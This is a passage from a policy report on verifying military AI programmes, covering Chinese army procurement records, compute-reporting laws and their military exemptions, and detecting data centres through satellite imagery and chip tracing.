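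Ownership is uncertain too, because the study relies on what companies disclose about themselves. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the firms reporting no state ownership, won 20 contracts. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues expect that many firms in this category have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

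Estimates of total spending are weaker still. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that 1.9 per cent of contracts concerned AI, applied that share to China's equipment budget of about $86 billion and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They assumed that AI's share of spending equals its share of public contracts. The 205 AI contracts with published prices totalled only about $49 million over eight months. The estimate could be too high if AI contracts are usually much smaller than contracts for ships and aircraft, although the researchers regarded it as a minimum. It could also be too low if AI is more common in secret contracts.

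### What the army asks for

Tender requests show more than awards do about what the buyer intends to do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and concentrates on those about command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. In one, the PLA sought better recognition of camouflaged people. In others, it asked for software to identify targets by combining satellite radar, photographs and video, or to assess bomb damage from the air.

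A target-recognition request from an army is strong evidence of a military purpose, but the wording can mislead. The Chinese word for "target" is also the normal term for an object that a computer has to find in an image. Probasco and colleagues warn that some requests about "target detection" in space may concern tracking satellites rather than attacking them.

Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the PLA was trying out prototypes. It also suggests that bidders had done much of the underlying research before the PLA issued the requests. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and they do not show whether a product worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

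### Research that the army did not buy

An award notice from an army unit identifies the customer, but it records only what the army pays for. If a science ministry has already paid for the research, the army may pay only for a finished product or for adapting it, and the research will not appear in any military notice.

The PLA's use of commercial language models shows how large the omission can be. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes military requests from 2025 for systems built on DeepSeek's models, including one to control groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, had already developed the models, so the price of such a system would cover installing and adapting a model but not training it.

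A notice can still lead to a supplier that has received public money. In 2016 a former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden. The governments of Fujian province and the Guangxi region soon invested heavily in it, according to McFaul and colleagues. Tengden won six AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. It also sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

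The chain from the Rocket Force to two regional governments is useful to a monitor, but it does not show that the investments paid for the TB-001. Tengden is also classed as reporting no state ownership, so that label does not rule out state money. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that many of the 273 suppliers in the 2020 contracts had received capital, equipment, staff or information from the state, directly or indirectly. Neither they nor McFaul and colleagues give the share of suppliers with civilian public funding, so only examples support the last step of the method, which links suppliers to that funding.

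Small private suppliers are particularly hard to trace. The 2025 study included 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum that shareholders have committed to invest), and 208 of them reported no state ownership. Few firms of that size publish detailed accounts. Two of the leading private suppliers, PIESAT and the drone maker JOUAV, are exceptions because they are listed on the Shanghai stock exchange.

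### Following the example programme

While the example electronics firm is training its model, a search for military awards would find nothing about the project. Suppose a year later the army announces a $250,000 contract for "image-processing modules for drone sights" and names an unfamiliar company as the winner. The business register shows that this company is a subsidiary of the electronics firm. The science ministry's list of awards then shows the parent's $20 million grant for recognising objects in aerial images.

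The monitor has now connected the army, the firm and the grant. The $250,000 would greatly understate the size of the programme, because the state support behind it was about $36 million. The grant could also have paid for port cameras. And the monitor would make the connection long after the firm had finished the model.

Earlier contracts could give a quicker lead, because the firm already sells ordinary sights to the army. In the earlier example, one of 200 image-recognition projects was a cover for military work, and inspectors who visited 20 at random in a year had a 10 per cent chance of reaching it. Suppose 25 of the 200 recipients have published army contracts, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the recipient with the cover project is among them. Inspectors who visit 20 of those 25 would have a 56 per cent chance of reaching it (0.7 × 20/25). They would have no chance if the state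 had given the work to a firm without army contracts.

The firm's own purchases might reveal the programme while it was still under way. The 2020 collection includes notices from state-owned defence firms as well as army units, and the missile and space group CASC placed 82 of the 343 AI contracts. If the example firm had to advertise its larger purchases, a request to label photographs of tanks could appear before the training began. A request to label "aerial images" would be far less useful, since the firm also has civilian customers.

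Researchers have also applied the method to civilian buyers. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 export-restricted, American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million, while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. A university's contract proves only that it bought the chips, so the monitor needs other evidence of military or intelligence ties.

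### Do the contracts show that military-civil fusion works?

McFaul and colleagues suggest that the large number of private suppliers may mean military-civil fusion is succeeding, but they do not claim that the policy caused the trend. China made the policy a national strategy in March 2015, and 73 of the private firms in their study were founded between 2015 and 2017. China's civilian technology industry also grew rapidly in those years, so many of the firms might have appeared anyway.

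The researchers also found that firms reporting no state ownership won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, almost the same as the 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. These figures seem to challenge the idea that state firms face little competition, but they can hide a large difference in success rates across all bids because, as the researchers acknowledge, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

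Suppose one state firm and nine private firms bid for each of 30 contracts, and each notice lists only the state firm and two of the private ones. If the state firm wins 10 contracts, both groups appear to win a third of their listed bids. But the private firms made 270 bids and won 20 contracts, a success rate of about 7 per cent.

The CSET studies do not establish a trend towards private suppliers. Private companies made up 61 per cent of suppliers in 2020 and 72 per cent of repeat winners in 2023 and 2024. However, the 2021 study counted every named supplier and checked ownership in financial databases, while the later one counted only repeat winners and relied on what they reported about themselves. State-owned firms also remain protected from competition for most major weapons.

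If the policy does succeed, tracing suppliers may become less useful. Suppose that 60 per cent of firms with hidden military projects have a public army contract, compared with 10 per cent of firms with innocent ones. Such contracts are then six times as common among firms with hidden projects. If the army starts buying from far more civilian firms and the shares rise to 80 and 40 per cent, they are only twice as common, so the monitor would have many more leads but each would be weaker evidence of a hidden project.

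### Shrinking access to Chinese records

Foreign researchers have lost access to some of the records they need for this work. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that the company database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number that year, which made it hard to check American government reports that had relied on it. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) reports that the Chinese authorities also restricted foreign access to financial data and academic journals. A Wall Street Journal report from the same year, summarised by investingLive, lists procurement documents among the affected records.

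*Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2022 document in which China's cabinet called for measures against leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", where harmless documents become revealing when combined. Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through internet connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10 per cent of the sites showed deliberate blocking. Most of the other inaccessible sites, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the total, had poor network connections, so a monitor should not treat every missing page as concealment.

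Researchers outside China can still reach some Chinese company records. The South China Morning Post reported that Qichacha had announced a version for overseas users with Beijing's approval, starting with businesses in Singapore and Hong Kong. Corporate investigators Hallahan, Rasmussen and Kwok (2025) write in *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* that Chinese records have become harder to reach from abroad, but that access has improved considerably over the past decade. Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for researchers, describes a company database that still shows foreigners basic details but requires a Chinese mobile number to see shareholders, which is a serious gap for tracing suppliers.

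Military notices are still available. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick were working with documents dated up to that year. The PLA has a reason to keep publishing notices because it wants bids from companies outside the traditional arms industry. If it restricted more requests to invited firms, it would hear from fewer companies. It already makes some follow-on purchases by invitation, so a supplier may disappear from the public record as its military business grows.

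A more immediate problem is that the evidence has become harder for outsiders to check. CSET put the raw award data for its 2021 study online. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because they are sensitive. Their findings may be just as reliable, but a government that wanted to accuse China of breaking an agreement would need copies of the requests that other governments could authenticate.

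Suppliers can also make themselves harder to trace. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the study found 540 requests for specific models of advanced chips and computing equipment. Its author, John Costello, said in a WireScreen statement that American export controls had led to more shell companies and name changes. If monitors used procurement records to enforce an arms-control agreement, suppliers would have a similar incentive to disguise themselves.

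### What American records add

The United States also advertises military AI work openly. In February 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies what they could offer for testing AI. The same month, the Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026) invited proposals for AI that helps programmers write software. Both notices appeared on SAM.gov, the federal government's site for contract opportunities.

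The larger advantage for a monitor is USAspending.gov, a public database of federal awards. It covers grants and loans from civilian departments as well as military contracts, and gives each recipient an identification number. A monitor can therefore search for one company and see its army contracts beside its science grants, whereas tracing a Chinese company means matching names across separate records.

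The database leaves out classified contracts, and the Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay. Main contractors have to report their larger direct subcontracts, but not those further down the chain, where a small software firm may be working. For some prototypes the Pentagon pays a consortium, and the entry may name the consortium's manager instead of the company that does the work. Descriptions are often only a few words long.

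If the example firm were American and its grant came from a federal agency, one search could show the $20 million and the firm's earlier sales of sights to the army. The monitor would not have to wait for the army to buy the finished software. But the search would not show the free computing time, because a city paid for it.

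## Compute-reporting rules: who must report, and the military exemptions

Financial records can show that a supplier had the money to train a model, but rarely that it trained one. Since 2023 several governments have tried to learn about the computing directly by requiring developers or data centres to report it. Most of these laws set a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which reporting is required. Lawmakers wrote them to manage the risks of powerful commercial models, save energy or enforce export controls, not to verify arms control. But a future agreement would probably borrow from them, because they are the main working examples of compulsory reporting on AI computing.

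### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, safety test results, and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast links.

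The duty to report clusters would have been more useful to a monitor of military AI than the duty to report models, because it applied regardless of what the owner used the machines for. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but those rules never took effect.

In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. After reporting, a company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters. The department expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

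A company planning a run for 1 January 2027 would have had to include it in its notice of 15 July 2026. The nuclear protocol's timetable would not require a report until 22 months after that notice.

The proposal had no exemption for work that companies did for the armed forces. It was based on the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the government prepare industry for national defence. The department wanted the information partly to make sure that arms manufacturers could use powerful civilian models. The proposal required individuals, companies and universities to report, but did not mention government agencies.

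President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not introduce formal licensing. The federal government therefore has no general inventory of large American clusters that it could show to another country.

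### The rules compared

The first row of the table is history, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other rules are in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule | 10²⁶ operations for a model; 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | Training plans, security and tests; cluster location and capacity | No exemption for companies |
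| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Providers of general-purpose models, to the European Commission | That a model has reached the threshold; computation and energy on request | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, to the public and the state's emergency office | Safety plans, intended uses, risk summaries, incidents | Allows national-security redactions; gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
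| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, to the public and the state's financial regulator | Much the same as California, plus the developer's owners | Allows national-security redactions; covers only nongovernmental developers |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips | Exporters and foreign data centres, to the Commerce Department | Licence applications, checks on customers, some monthly shipment reports | Depends on the customer's headquarters, not on military purpose |
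| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Data-centre operators, to a European database | Energy, water, floor area, data traffic | Excludes centres that serve only defence or civil protection |
| China's registration rules | None | Providers of certain public services, to the internet regulator | Type and use of the algorithm, self-assessment | Leaves out generative AI that is not offered to the public |

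### Europe's military exclusion

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

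Article 2(3), reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity doing the work, and the source of funding makes no difference. A state-owned firm working on a science grant can therefore benefit from it just as a defence ministry's laboratory can.

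*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that the defence policies of the EU and its members are subject to public international law. But international law does not yet require states to report military AI, so nothing replaces the reports that the exclusion removes.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some dual-use products. If a firm sells one system to both the army and the port authorities, the Act applies to the system but not to the army's use of it. Under the preamble, also on DATUREX's site, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones. The same recognition software could therefore be regulated in a port camera but not in a military drone. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog warns that national security, which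 the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish in practice from ordinary public security, which it covers.

A firm does not have to register a system to benefit from the exclusion. If a developer is missing from the Commission's records, outsiders cannot tell whether its work is military, too small to report or in breach of the law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data for many different tasks, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish each model's intended uses when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

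Several of the law's provisions affect military work without mentioning the armed forces. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and no part of the law applies where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Developers may also redact passages to protect national security. A developer that redacts a document must describe the reason, as far as secrecy permits. This could help a monitor a little, because a redaction attributed to national security gives the monitor something to ask about.

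New York's law has the same threshold and similar redactions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the "persons" it covers as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. Large developers must file a statement with the state, and those that are privately held must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer. That might expose a state fund that had invested through other funds and so would not appear on a list of direct shareholders.

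The New York law also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, as well as the Empire AI consortium, which runs a publicly funded computing centre for universities. Subsidised computing time is one way civilian money can reach military AI, though there may be good reasons to spare researchers the paperwork.

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the law can apply to developers headquartered elsewhere if they develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in New York. A similar law in Illinois adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California and New York both use computation to decide whom their laws cover, but neither statute requires developers to report the amount of computation or the location of clusters, so these laws would be a poor source for an inventory of computing power.

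### The chip rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo from renting large amounts of computing abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

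The exporter is expected to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the government presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers in other countries that train models for a restricted company. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a data centre that already has the chips must seek permission if it later starts to provide restricted access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rule to 19 November 2026, so data centres already providing such access have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027.

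For the United States, this rule comes closest to arms-control monitoring, because it can produce information about a rival's computing without the rival's consent. It avoids the attribution problem by relying on where a company is headquartered. The department had moved in this direction in May 2025, when it warned that training AI for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Relying on headquarters may be reasonable for an export control, where a mistake means a lost sale. It would be a weak basis for accusing China of breaking a treaty, because most Chinese companies that rent chips presumably have civilian reasons.

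A programme like the example could also stay under the threshold. If its 500 chips were H100s, they would total about 8 million units, or two-thirds of the limit. A Chinese firm could even rent 500 chips at each of two data centres if the centres were not linked and had no other restricted customers.

Parts of the rule may not survive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. A bill to extend the department's authority to remote access has not become law.

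### Energy reports and China's registers

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use each year. The threshold covers the computing centre in the example programme. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 500 chips would draw up to about 640 kilowatts. But the operator reports totals for the whole centre without naming its customers, and the public sees only combined figures for many centres. The directive exempts data centres that work exclusively for defence or civil protection, but a commercial centre that rents some of its machines to an army still has to report.

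Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Together, those figures would show how much AI computing a centre could do and roughly how heavily it was using its machines.

China's registration rules are based on influence over public opinion rather than on computing. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules issued in 2023 extended registration to generative AI services, such as chatbots, that have similar influence. The regulator publishes the names of registered services and companies, so in this respect foreigners can see more than they could have under the American order. But the 2023 rules do not apply to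 organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, such as a military laboratory or an electronics firm whose software goes only into army sights.

### How large is 10²⁶ operations?

A cluster's useful speed is below its theoretical maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations a second performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful ones. It therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, and just under three days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵.

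A cluster would need about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example programme to reach the order's cluster threshold. A developer could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations with only about 8,000 of these chips by spreading it over a year. The order's separate threshold for models would have covered such a run, but only if the developer reported it honestly.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, reaching the 10²⁶-operation threshold costs about $174 million, and reaching the 10²⁵ threshold costs about $17 million. The example programme used $1.2 million of computing time. The table compares its training compute with that of some published models. Google's researchers reported the figure for their model, and the others are calculated from reported computing time, or from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

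| Training | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter language model with 100 million tokens of new text | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00004% |
| Google's largest Vision Transformer for recognising images, 2020 | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.004% |
| DINOv3, Meta's general-purpose image model, 2025 | 9 × 10²² | 0.09% |
| The example programme | 7 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

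The first row uses a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A firm with eight chips could finish the work in less than four hours. Meta reported 61,440 chip-hours for the final training of DINOv3, about an eighth of the example firm's total, so the example is generous for a recognition model.

### Why the reports seldom reveal military work

Most recognition models would be too small to appear in these reports even if every military exemption disappeared. The example programme would have to be 14 times larger to reach the European threshold and about 145 times larger to reach the American ones. Its model would probably also fall outside the European and state definitions, because it only recognises vehicles in aerial images and so is not general-purpose. The revoked American rule was broader and would have covered any AI model above 10²⁶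 operations.

A much lower threshold of 10²³ operations would require reports from anyone who spent about $175,000 or more on computing for a single model. That would include the example firm, but also many companies and university groups with no military business. The reports would help only if they described each model's purpose in more detail than the title of the example firm's grant does.

Exemptions matter more for large military models. An army might train its own language model to analyse intelligence, which could well require more than 10²⁵ operations. If the model never went on sale and the army used it only for military purposes, the army would not have to report it to the European Commission. The largest military projects are therefore the most likely to benefit from an exemption, even though a compute threshold is best suited to catching them.

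Armies can also avoid large training runs by adapting a model that someone else has already trained. In 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built from one of Meta's freely available Llama models. They adapted it with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount of training. There was no sign that the army had put the chatbot into service. The PLA has since asked suppliers for systems based on DeepSeek's models. The original training of DeepSeek-V3 used only about a third of the compute specified in the European threshold.

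None of the laws would reliably cover a weapons firm that adapts another company's model using little computation. California and New York add later fine-tuning to the computation used for the original training, but they define a developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A weapons firm that uses 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to adapt another company's model does not qualify as a developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation.

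Sometimes no further training is needed, as with the OpenAI models on Los Alamos's classified Venado supercomputer. A report filed when the developer trained them would have been accurate but would not have covered this later use.

### What a national inventory could add

These rules are more promising for finding where a large programme could be than for proving that it exists. An army that wanted to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would need about 3,200 of the example programme's chips working together. If a complete inventory of a state's clusters showed only 40 that large, monitors could ignore the rest. Inspectors who could visit 20 clusters a year would then have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the right one within a year, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier example of 200 projects.

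The inventory would not show inspectors what the army was doing there, and the advantage disappears if the programme can run on 500 chips or the state leaves the cluster off the list. But an omission can itself be a sign, because an unlisted building that draws 50 megawatts and looks like a data centre in satellite images would be an obvious place to ask about.

The same comparison can work for a whole country. Suppose trade and production records suggest a country has 500,000 advanced chips. Its inventory lists 440,000, and a survey finds another 30,000 in clusters too small to report. The remaining 30,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. But they could also be broken, in a warehouse or smuggled abroad, and the estimate of the total could easily be off by more than 30,000. A monitor would have reason to ask questions, but not proof of a secret cluster.

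Military exemptions make such gaps much harder to interpret, since a government can say that any missing chips are in defence centres it does not have to list. Reporting rules could require a single total for all exempt computing. If the government declared 25,000 chips in defence centres, without saying where they were, the unexplained gap would fall to 5,000. The government would also be committed to a figure that later evidence could contradict. The published chapter totals in Russia's budget allow a similar check on secret defence spending.

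### Exchanging the reports

A treaty partner would see very little of this information under existing law. The American proposal of 2024 treated companies' reports as confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such reports unless the president decides withholding them would harm national defence. Public-records laws in California and New York do not cover the risk summaries and incident reports those states receive. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York can send them to "other governmental entities", but neither statute provides for exchanges with foreign countries. The European energy database also keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential.

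A government that wanted to share reports could follow existing precedents. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that drafted the compute rule, already collects information from American firms for two arms-control treaties. Companies report certain nuclear research and equipment under the Additional Protocol, and certain chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States uses these reports to prepare its declarations to the international inspectors. The same procedure could work for clusters. Companies would report to their own government, which would remove trade secrets and send the rest to its treaty partner.

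The nuclear precedent also has a military exemption. The United States accepted the Additional Protocol on condition that it could exclude activities with direct national security significance. This exemption does little harm in the nuclear case, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and the protocol is not meant to limit them. In an agreement on military AI, the same exemption could exclude exactly the activities the other side wants to know about.

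An agreement to declare training runs, like the one Daley imagines, could use much lower thresholds than today's laws. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a drastic draft treaty. It would require states to register and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The example programme, at 7 × 10²³ operations, would be legal under that limit, but its 500 chips would be far above the registration threshold. The limits are meant to prevent dangerous AI from emerging anywhere, not to separate civilian from military work, so a monitor would still have to establish what the example firm was training.

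Any exchange would have to balance transparency against security, because a full list of large clusters, with addresses and owners, would also help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or espionage. Governments might begin by sharing the number of clusters in each size range. If one side declared 12 clusters with more than 10,000 chips and the other saw 15 likely sites in satellite images, they could discuss the discrepancy without either having disclosed an address. The declaring state could explain that three of the sites held ordinary cloud servers, though it might then have to let someone check.

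As of December 2026, the United States and China do not have comparable reports to exchange. The United States collects information on some foreign data centres but has no general register of its own clusters. China registers public services but does not measure the computing behind them. Before they could exchange comparable reports, each would have to require its own companies to report the same things in the same units, and decide whether its armed forces would report at all.

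## Monitoring data centres: separating military from civilian use

A government can detect a large data centre in another state without relying on that state's reports, because the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment are visible from above. Learning which chips are inside, who uses them and for what requires cooperation.

### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI measures AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert this into the power available to the computers. They then divide that power by the amount each chip and its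 supporting equipment need to get the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Most estimates of data centre power are rough. At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same sites, so errors elsewhere may be larger. It expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

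Outsiders also have to guess the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia whose computers can draw 170 megawatts. It estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming it uses Huawei's own chips. The same 170 megawatts would run about 117,000 actual H100s. A wrong guess about the chips could therefore change the estimate by more than 40 per cent, even if the power figure were exact.

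Satellite images are particularly good for checking announcements about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images suggest they were only nearing completion in August, although the builder may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. In much of arms control, a party similarly accepts a limit, others count, and a discrepancy leads to a correction.

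Once a data centre is finished, ordinary images reveal much less about what happens there. Thermal images can help, because working computers give off heat. SatVu, a company that photographs heat from space, has published an image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas that shows activity in its cooling systems and substations. Heat can show that computers are working, but not whether they are running AI or, as at this site, mining bitcoin.

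### How much computing capacity trackers have located

Epoch AI's public database of data centres started in November 2025 with 13 American sites. These held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By July 2026 the database covered more than 60 sites and about 27 per cent of the world's deployed capacity, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

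The share that Epoch AI has not located could therefore be from about a fifth to 70 per cent. Most of this need not be secret, because the database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and misses many smaller ones. Coverage also varies by country. Only three of the 60 largest sites in the July data were in China. China may have fewer large sites, but Epoch AI also has less information about countries that publish few permits.

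Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size needs large cooling towers, which would look odd on a modest building. A site a tenth of the size has cooling units similar to those on hospitals and supermarkets. They examined the results of an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are a very small test, and they acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. They could not rule out that a state could deliberately conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

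Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most offices, computers tend to draw steady power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. An earlier study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A monitor could plausibly examine every site above 10 megawatts, but could hardly examine every site above 0.1 megawatts.

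Suppose the computing centre in the example programme has 4,000 chips, including the 500 that the firm borrows. If the chips were H100s, the centre would draw about 5 megawatts, which would put it in the range where the classifier failed. The failure would not matter much, because the city advertises the centre to local companies. The monitor's difficulty is finding out what one of the centre's users is doing.

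### Tracing the chips

Advanced chips are easier to follow than buildings because so few companies make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

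Sales records could therefore give some warning of a large secret cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that would register clusters larger than 16 H100s, relies partly on this idea, arguing that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. It suggests that inspectors could check samples of sales records.

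For the example programme, sales records would lead to the computing centre, which owns the chips, rather than to the electronics firm. Companies often rent computing, and Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot find out who uses a data centre even when it has measured the site accurately.

### What the main proposals require

Identifying users and their work takes cooperation, which brings back the risk that monitoring will serve spying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

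1. Did the declared computing take place as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the known data centres do anything else?
4. Are there any undeclared data centres or large collections of chips?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, though nobody knows how well these would work against a small, loyal team. The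 equipment needs substantial research before it could withstand a determined state.

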